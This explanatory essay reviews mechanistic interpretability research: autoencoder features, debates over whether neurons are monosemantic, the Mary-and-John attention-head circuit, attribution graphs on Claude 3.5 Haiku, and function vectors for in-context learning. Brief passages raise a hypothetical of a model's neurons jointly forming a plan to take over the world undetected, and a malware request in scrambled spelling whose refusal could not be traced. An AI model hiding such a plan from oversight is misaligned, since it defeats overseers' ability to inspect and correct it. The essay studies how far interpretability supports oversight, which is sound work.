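Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting values. Only about 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 appeared in both versions. Autoencoders with the λ penalty shared more features across runs than those that keep the k largest strengths. Two dictionaries that divide the activations differently can both be useful, but they can't both be the list of the model's true features.

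Interpretable labels also turned out to be weak evidence that a model had learned the features they described. One group trained autoencoders on untrained transformers, whose weights were random numbers, and the automatic labels scored about as well as those for trained transformers. This can happen because even a random network gives the word "cat" the same starting list of numbers every time, and an autoencoder can recover a "cat" feature from that list. Some features in the trained models clearly came from learned computation, but researchers could not distinguish the two cases using the average scores they usually quoted.

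Researchers tested the practical value of autoencoder features by comparing them with simple probes. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with ordinary ones across 113 datasets, including cases with few examples, wrong labels or a shift between the training and test texts. The features sometimes helped on a single dataset but gave no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a linear probe for harmful requests was nearly perfect even on kinds of prompt it had not seen, while classifiers built on a few autoencoder features did worse. The team said it would give autoencoders lower priority. Its leader, Neel Nanda, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become a "big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring.

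These comparisons favour the probe because people had already labelled the examples. An autoencoder needs no labels, which matters more for the 2006 test than accuracy on a known concept. Still, researchers had hoped for a definitive inventory of a model's concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the mood by 2025 as confused and miserable. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

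### The cat-and-car neuron

The case against neurons as the basic units had rested partly on a few memorable examples. The best known was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the interpretation that was standard for years, that the neuron represented several unrelated features. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron with a single meaning monosemantic.

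Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and had helped make the example famous, rejected that reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. He looked again at pictures he had seen hundreds of times, asked what single thing they might have in common, and saw that the neuron detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes push its value the other way.

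He claims that neurons generally grow by what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts with one function and gains others, each a reasonable extension of one it already has. A language-model neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only that it detects "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it an arbitrary mixture.

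Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been interpretable, and people had attributed this to superposition. He retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He repeated this over a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had one neuron for cars in general where larger ones had several for particular kinds of car, but they did not start to combine unrelated things. He also withdrew the circuit that he and Chris Olah had offered as an example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. He now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

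All of this is compatible with superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition and polysemantic neurons are separate things. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. Their output directions must overlap, even if each neuron responds to only one feature. So the residual stream would still be hard to read even if Cammarata succeeded completely.

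### From 1.7% to 90%

The figures that attracted most attention concern language models:

| Model | What the researchers counted | Standard | Share that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 307,200 neurons | an automatic description accounts for over half the variance in the neuron's activation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | a random sample of 500 neurons | one main meaning | about 70% |
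| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles | one main job, often with related offshoots | about 90% |

The first two rows at least concern the same model. Cammarata started the 2023 project while he was at OpenAI, and 1.7% was the project's most generous figure. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the count behind that figure, 5,203 neurons. The figure of about 70% comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Its sample of 500 neurons is large enough that chance in which neurons were chosen would typically shift the result by only about two percentage points.

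But the standard changed between the two rows. In 2023, a neuron needed a short description from which an LLM could predict how strongly it would respond to each token, whereas in 2026 it needed one main meaning. The "do it yourself" neuron might well pass the 2026 test but fail the 2023 one, because a description that mentions only "iy" would miss the offshoots. The tools had also improved, so some of the rise is genuine, but measuring how much would require applying one standard to both years.

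The third row also counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's value, positive or negative. In the MLPs of recent models, a neuron's value can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and a negative value adds the neuron's fixed list to the stream with its sign reversed. A neuron whose positive values track one concept and whose negative values track an unrelated one therefore counts as two successes, where an older count would have recorded one polysemantic neuron. Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, about 7% have two related functions and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the shares depend on the threshold for ignoring weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to his associates and his supporters' hats.

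Researchers do not agree on what "monosemantic" means. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use for a unit: responding to a coherent set of inputs, detecting one concept reliably, having a short description, playing one causal role, and resisting further division. The same unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the essay is important but denies that the field made a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

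### What critics said and what later tests found

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". IBTimes UK reports that Nanda disagreed, calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined what counts as a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

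His more important objection is that knowing part of what a neuron means is not enough to rule out dangerous behaviour. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Accurate labels for the two neurons would not reveal the plan. A researcher would need to know everything the neurons do, including in combination and on texts that nobody has tried, rather than just each neuron's "one main job".

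roon had predicted that even Yudkowsky would have to lower his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. According to IBTimes UK, Yudkowsky replied with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions, though Mowshowitz interprets him as having lowered his estimate slightly. Yudkowsky was responding to what the essay implies about AI risk, not to the 2006 test.

The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which they tested in several ways. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell with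 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted values that a model had predicted from its description, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage in the range where the neuron is most active.

This is stronger evidence than labels alone, because the descriptions had to predict something and the predictions had to work in place of the neuron. But the 95% is only for telling a neuron's own passages from random ones, and a label like "boats" could do well at that even if the neuron responds only to steamships. Nanda's objection applies to the missing 27%, and Bushnaq's warning about small changes in loss also applies. Under the scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, where loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, a 2.9% rise in loss corresponds to training with a little over 40% less computing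 power. The law predates these models and gives only a rough estimate, but the rise is not negligible. Tigges and colleagues themselves accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) tested how far the sparsity result extends in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9%. The companion's model needed 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen blocks, with one always-active block left alone. Gemma 3 models, which use every MLP neuron on every token, needed 37.9% at the smallest size and 21.5% at the largest. The share fell as the models grew, but the number of neurons rose, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Reading all the neurons that matter for one token would therefore take longer in a bigger model,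 even if each neuron is clearer.

Others doubt that results on ordinary text carry over to the cases that matter. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people wanted interpretability because models do unexpected things in unexpected situations. A description that works on a standard collection of texts has not been tested in such situations.

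The most useful independent work looks at what neurons output instead of what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds both to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, which explains a pairing that otherwise looks arbitrary. An automatic description based on when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. Across the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's view that many supposed mixtures come from looking at neurons in the wrong way, although a shared name is a weaker connection than a shared concept.

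*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same two researchers, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering models. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, such as simple probes. Neurons also have the advantage of needing neither a second network nor labels.

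### Changing the weights or taking them apart

Autoencoders and neuron descriptions are both used to study a model after ordinary training. Another approach is to train a model that is easier to interpret. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

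One of these circuits closes a quotation with the right kind of mark. Two MLP neurons turn the opening mark into one signal that a quotation has begun and another for whether the mark is single or double. An attention head later finds the first signal and copies the second to the end of the text, where it raises the score of the matching mark. A person can check every step, but the algorithm is simple enough that a programmer in the 1970s could have written it. Training such models also takes far more computing power than training ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

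Weight decomposition splits a model's weight matrices into pieces without changing the model. In one version, each piece detects a single direction in its input and writes a single direction to its output. Training requires that the pieces add up to the original matrix and that, for any given text, most of them can be removed without changing the result. *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Lee Sharkey of Goodfire, uses the days of the week to illustrate why this might be worthwhile. Seven separate features would miss that the days form a circle, on which a single rotation turns any day into the next. The weights perform that rotation, so a method that works on weights might find it. The first tests, in 2025, used toy networks whose correct decomposition the researchers already knew.

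These approaches may be complementary. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts that different parts of the model will need different tools. He thinks MLPs are already fairly tractable, but attention may need weight decomposition, and the residual stream may need a method that finds small groups of dimensions. If he is right, the choice between features and neurons depends partly on which part of the transformer researchers are studying.

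### Whether a list of units explains anything

Most of the units that researchers have catalogued would individually fail the 2006 test, because they represent ordinary concepts such as a bridge, a V shape or "do it yourself". Some are oddly specific, such as the neuron Cammarata describes for the sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative, but even that concept is built from familiar parts and anyone can understand it from the description. The idea that each such concept has its own unit also predates 2006. Horace Barlow argued in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) that perception depends on a small number of active neurons, each representing something about as complex as what a word names. Even recursive generalisation has a close precursor. In *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987), the linguist George Lakoff described categories that spread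 outwards from a central case through a chain of sensible extensions, until the outer members have little in common.

The scoring is also biased. Researchers count a unit as a success if a person or an LLM can describe it in a few words, which nearly guarantees that the successes will be familiar concepts. If a model does contain concepts that nobody had in 2006, they are more likely to be among the 2–4% of poles that remain unexplained, or among those whose labels are only roughly right.

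Cammarata sees the catalogue as a beginning. Each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword, so he expects the work to get easier and thinks a whole network may be easier to understand than a chosen part. This is plausible and a good reason to build the catalogue. But Anthropic acknowledged in 2024, according to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), that finding millions of features did not explain the model's computations. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik made a similar point about his own field in *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002). He imagined colleagues who remove a radio's components one at a time, record which removals stop the music, and name every part. Their catalogue would be accurate, but they still could not repair a radio whose parts were intact but badly tuned, because they would not know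 how the parts interact.

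## How a computation is traced, and how far the trace can be trusted

To find out how a model's parts interact, researchers have to follow one computation from the text to the answer. In the best-known early attempt, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied a single kind of sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small (the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model) continues with "Mary". The researchers attributed this mainly to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

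They generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56. A simple procedure would get all of these right: list the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The heads divide up roughly that work:

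| Heads | Where they work | What they attend to | What they pass on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | a record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | the second "John" | the first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
| Induction | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | the same position, found through the previous-token record |
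| S-inhibition (S for subject) | the final "to" | the second "John" | a signal that turns attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | the final "to" | "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | the final "to" | "Mary" | a lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | the final "to" | mostly names | a higher score for "Mary" if the name-movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these groups by working backwards from the answer with a technique they called path patching. Unlike ordinary patching, it replaces an activation along only one route. They ran the model on the Mary sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Ann and Tom went to the store, Sue gave a drink to". They then recomputed the first run's final scores using one head's output from the second run, while every other head kept its original output. If Mary's lead over John shrank, that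 head contributed directly to the answer.

Three heads near the end of the model had a large effect of this kind. These name-movers attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copied whatever name they attended to. When the researchers passed a name through one of these heads' matrices, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

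The next round of patching changed only the name-movers' queries, which determine where they attend. It identified four earlier heads, called S-inhibition heads. Replacing their contribution made the name-movers attend more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so the researchers then patched the heads that write to that position and found the duplicate-token and induction heads.

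Those heads mainly pass on a position, not a name. Patching in outputs from sentences with an altered position signal reduced Mary's lead by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. Programmers have used stored locations, called pointers, since the 1960s, so the circuit would not pass the 2006 test, but it was new to find that training on text had produced a pointer.

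### How much the 26 heads explain

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. The first, faithfulness, requires the circuit to perform the task about as well as the whole model. To test this, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences. Mary's lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

This figure depends on what the averages preserve. An average still contains anything that all the sentences share, including the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains why the model predicts Mary rather than John, but not why it predicts a name at all. The researchers also left the MLPs intact, although the model cannot do the task with all the MLPs after the first layer disabled.

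Faithfulness can also be high when the circuit is missing something. Removing all the name-movers from the full model reduced Mary's lead by only 5%, though the researchers had expected the model to fail. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers added eight of these backups to the circuit. Biologists call this degeneracy, which Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally described in *Degeneracy and Complexity in Biological Systems* (2001) as the ability of structurally different parts to do the same job.

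The second criterion, completeness, addresses this problem. If a circuit C contains everything relevant in the model M, then removing any set of heads K should do the same damage to both:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K

Here F is Mary's average lead. The circuit passed when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But it was incomplete by this test when they built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, which produced gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original lead.

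The circuit met the third criterion, minimality, which requires every head in it to matter, though some heads contributed only about 1% of the lead. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's lead, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. The smaller circuit therefore scored better on faithfulness, even though it was easier to show that it was incomplete.

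### Attribution graphs

An attention head is a large unit that may do many unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced a method that uses smaller units, called features, and includes the MLPs. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt.

The researchers begin by training a substitute for the MLPs. A sparse autoencoder copies its input, whereas this substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, predicts the MLPs' outputs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

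aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷₗ is the substitute for the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises inaccurate outputs and the use of many features at once.

The substitute is an imperfect copy of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The substitute's top choice for the next token matched the original's on only half of these prompts.

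So for each prompt they want to explain, the researchers add back the difference between the real MLP output and the substitute's, at every layer and token. These error terms make the results match exactly, but only for that prompt. They also freeze the attention weights, and the numbers by which the model rescales its stream, at their values from the original run. A head with frozen weights only averages and multiplies by fixed matrices, so the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear:

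influence of feature s on feature t = strength of s × weight from s to t

The weight from s to t is the sum over every route between them through the stream and the frozen heads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature for saying a capital, and −0.2 from an error term. Its total input is exactly 3.

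Even a short prompt can produce millions of these influences, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs and rescale the influences on each feature to add up to 1. Then they multiply the rescaled influences along each path to the answer and add up the products. If A is the table of rescaled influences, the totals are A + A² + A³ + …. By default they keep the features responsible for about 80% of the influence on the answer, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and one connection in 500. Then they group similar features by hand. In *Correlation and Causation* (1921), the geneticist Sewall Wright also multiplied coefficients along the paths of a causal diagram and added up the results.

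The pruned graph describes the substitute model, so the last step is to test it on the original. The researchers suppress a group of features and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Correctly predicting one feature's direct effect on another is weak evidence for the graph. With attention frozen, that effect is almost certain to appear, because the experiment relies on the same weights as the graph. Correct predictions of indirect effects, where one feature excites a second that excites a third, are more informative.

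The researchers also have some freedom in how they run these tests. They often push a feature to a negative value because setting it to zero changes too little, and they usually choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. In a more systematic check on 20 prompts, the rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and the measured effect of removing it was 0.72. The graph's predictions were reasonably good a few layers downstream but much worse many layers later.

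### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Its cases include addition and the planning of rhymes. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model may reach this answer by identifying the state as Texas and then finding its capital, or it may have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

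The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas excite features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" excite features for saying a capital. Together, the Texas and say-a-capital features lead to "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin".

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

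In the best test, the researchers swapped the features for one state with those for another. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those of another state, the model answered with that state's capital. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, and merely damaging the Texas features might have produced any number of other wrong answers. A later part of the computation must therefore be able to take a state and find its capital. The swap does not measure how much of the ordinary answer comes through Texas and how much through the direct connections. Other swaps, using places that are not US states, sometimes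 needed a stronger intervention.

The two-step route has a precursor in databases. Edgar Codd's *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (1970) defined the join, an operation that can answer the same question by combining a table of cities and states with a table of states and capitals.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

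The method sometimes fails because it freezes attention without explaining it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but omits the match between the two "Aunts" that makes an induction head attend there. Researchers had explained that match in a small transformer in 2021, so the newer method explains less here than that earlier work did. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the option labelled B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

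Error terms can also hide most of the computation. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost all the activity on the scrambled words was in error terms, and they could not trace the refusal to its source. This gap matters because people who want to misuse a model have reason to write unusual prompts. The graphs also omit features that other features have switched off, unless a researcher already suspects that they matter.

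Even the visible features may be too specific to describe a general mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

Other groups can now check the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a library for making attribution graphs of open models, with an interactive display on the website Neuronpedia. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have collaborated on replications and extensions. Goodfire's replication used a mechanism that researchers already knew, so the graph could be compared with an earlier account. But this test relies on the earlier account being right, and such accounts may have gaps, as the one of the Mary-and-John circuit does.

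### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

To score a circuit, researchers remove the rest of the model and put zeros, averages, or activations from another prompt in its place. In 2024 Joseph Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices about how this is done, which Ameisen and colleagues call an important concern. A score of 87% therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers removed the rest of the model.

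Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the scores at least ranked circuits correctly. They took known circuits for fourteen tasks, four of them in ordinary language models, and made variants by replacing some components with the same number from outside the circuit. They scored each variant on how close its output probabilities were to the full model's, and measured on separate prompts how often its answers matched the full model's. A misranking is a pair in which the circuit with the higher score matches the full model's answers less often.

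When the researchers filled the gaps with activations from other prompts, the score misranked only 4% to 8% of variant pairs on the four language-model tasks, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were on average 1 to 4 percentage points worse. When they used zeros instead, the score misranked 53% of pairs on a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year, which is about as bad as random guessing, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were about 26 points worse.

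Geng and colleagues also found misrankings in 13% to 24% of pairs of circuits produced by four automatic search methods, even with activations from other prompts. This is more worrying because these methods use such scores to select what to keep, so a better search won't help if the better circuit scores lower.

Their explanation is that removing the rest of the model changes the inputs to the parts that remain. A circuit can then be preferred because it works well with the replacement signals, whether or not it describes what the intact model does. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the wrong preference reversed in 96 of them.

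Their conclusion depends on accepting agreement between answers as the standard. They measured this agreement after replacing the missing parts with activations from other prompts, so this standard also involves an altered model. Two circuits can also give the same answers by different means. The experiment shows that the worse of two circuits can get the better score, but it doesn't show that the other circuit is the model's actual mechanism.

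### The same sentence in different words

An attribution graph is exact for one prompt because it includes error terms. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined what happens to the features when the wording changes. They used sparse autoencoders and single-layer transcoders for five small open models, without prompt-specific corrections. They replaced one word with a dictionary synonym, replaced many words, or had an LLM rephrase the sentence. Then they listed the 20 strongest features before and after the change, and divided the number in both lists by the number in either.

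With the autoencoder for GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym reduced this overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, so only about eight or nine of the 20 features remained. After a full rephrasing, the overlap was 0.05, or about two features. The overlap was much higher with the autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, averaging 0.78, or about 17 features, after a single synonym replacement.

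Ladner and Althoff then proved limits on the error instead of only sampling it. For a region of activations that covers the possible synonyms, they computed a bound δ on how far any entry of the substitute's output can differ from the original. In an early layer of GPT-2, δ was below 1 for the autoencoder, but the synonyms changed the model's activations by similar amounts. The bounds were worse in later layers. Each proof covers only one layer, because the method cannot yet follow a whole set of inputs through the model.

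Retraining GPT-2's autoencoder with the proof procedure reduced the proven error by about 90% at the layer tested. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a change of wording. GPT-2 itself may be partly responsible, since it changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym substitutions. Dictionary synonyms can also change the meaning of a sentence. Unstable features are evidence that the autoencoder is a poor stand-in for the model only if the model's own computation stays the same, and here it often changed.

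### Two circuits, one behaviour

Different procedures can give the same answers on every sentence in a test set. In the Mary-and-John sentences, one rule is to choose the name that appears only once. Another is to choose the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. Both give "Mary" for every template.

Adding a sentence about Mary distinguishes the counting rule from the grammatical rule. In one example from Wang and colleagues, "Mary had a good day" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift. Both names now appear twice, so the counting rule no longer picks out either one, while the grammatical rule still gives "Mary". GPT-2 rated the wrong name more likely in 23.4% of such cases, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. The model evidently relies on repetition, as the circuit implies, but not on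 repetition alone, since it still rated the correct name more likely in most cases. The researchers admit that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

New sentences do not help if two circuits always give the same answer. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits that gives the right answer if either one works. A researcher who finds only circuit 1 will measure perfect faithfulness. The same score would result if circuit 1 were the only one, or if circuit 2 were a backup that started working only when circuit 1 failed:

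| What the model contains | Keep only circuit 1 | Remove only circuit 1 | Circuit 2 in a normal run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit 1 alone | right answer | wrong answer | absent |
| Two circuits working in parallel | right answer | right answer | active |
| Circuit 1 with a backup | right answer | right answer | inactive |

Removing circuit 1 shows whether the model has another route. To find out whether the model normally uses that route, the researcher also has to look at circuit 2 when nothing has been removed. GPT-2 doesn't fit the table exactly, because four of its eight backup heads already behaved much like name-movers in the intact model.

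Edward Moore proved in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that, for any finite experiment on a machine's inputs and outputs, a different machine would have given the same results. Interpretability researchers can also read and change every activation, but they still have to choose which combinations to test. The 26 heads in the Mary-and-John circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. A pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes, and therefore far more subsets.

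## How models learn from examples in the prompt

In-context learning means doing a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", an LLM answers "dirty". Other examples in the same format make it translate words or name capitals. No program in 2006 could do this for whatever task someone typed in, though a narrow version existed. In *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network on many quadratic functions and froze its weights. The network could then learn a new quadratic function from example inputs and outputs alone.

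The generality of this learning therefore needs explaining. The model has to work out the task from the examples, keep track of it, and carry it out. Researchers know a fair amount about how models keep track of the task and something about how they combine the examples, but much less about how they carry the task out.

### Copying what followed last time

The simplest mechanism is the induction circuit, the pair of heads that completed "Mr D" with "urs". It also works on a string with no meaning, such as K 7 Q 3 K:

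| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | K | 7 | Q | 3 | K |
| Previous token, as recorded by the first head | none | K | 7 | Q | 3 |

At position 5, the second head searches the bottom row for the current token, K. It finds a match at position 2 and copies the token at that position, 7. After the model outputs 7, the same search finds a match at position 3, and the model outputs Q. The two heads can repeat a string of any length this way, including one that never appeared in training.

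Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They compared a model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th, since a model that uses context well should predict the later token better. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats, the unit of loss. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while induction heads were forming, it rose to roughly 0.4 nats, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 (e^0.4) times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

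This pattern held across dozens of models, but one-layer models, which can't contain the circuit, never showed the jump. The researchers then changed the architecture so that a head could blend each token's key with the previous token's key, which is what the first head in the circuit does. After this change, one-layer models showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the effect. The researchers did not run that experiment on their large models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational.

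Some induction heads also match text that is similar but not identical. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head matched words across English, French and German. Another matched lines that shared a template, such as a month followed by an animal. At "January bird", it attended mainly to the earlier "April fish" and not to "grey bird". On similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on lines with the same template.

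Olsson and colleagues call this "in-context nearest neighbors", and nearest-neighbour search is on Yudkowsky's list of excluded methods. John Cleary and Ian Witten's *Data Compression Using Adaptive Coding and Partial String Matching* (1984) describes an even closer precursor, a program that predicts the next character of a file from what followed earlier occurrences of the last few characters.

### A vector for the task

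Literal copying can't produce "dirty" when the word isn't in the prompt. The model needs some representation of the task "give the opposite". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports one that can be moved from one prompt to another.

They ran a model on many prompts that gave examples of opposites, and averaged each attention head's output at the final token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer illustrated any task, and restored one head's average output at a time:

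effect of a head = P(right answer, with the head's average restored) − P(right answer, without it)

They repeated this for many tasks and kept the heads with the largest average effect, which in GPT-J were 10 out of 448. The sum of those heads' average outputs for a task is its function vector. Finally, they added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts with no examples and on prompts with shuffled ones. These are the average accuracies over six tasks:

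| Model | No examples | With the vector | Shuffled examples | With the vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The figures cover only questions that GPT-J answers correctly after ten genuine examples, so with the vector and no examples, it answered a little over half of the questions it could answer with ten. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary prose. Given the prompt "When I think of the word X, it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of X 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it.

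Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They removed up to 20% of the heads and tested accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also strong function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads that were not also strong induction heads still lowered accuracy significantly. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

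The 2022 and 2025 results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different measures. The 2022 measure was the gap in loss between early and late tokens. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The 2025 comparison also somewhat favors function-vector heads, because researchers identify them by their effect on few-shot answers but identify induction heads by how they attend to random strings. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by using separate tasks to choose the heads and test them, but heads chosen for helping on one set of few-shot tasks still have an advantage on another.

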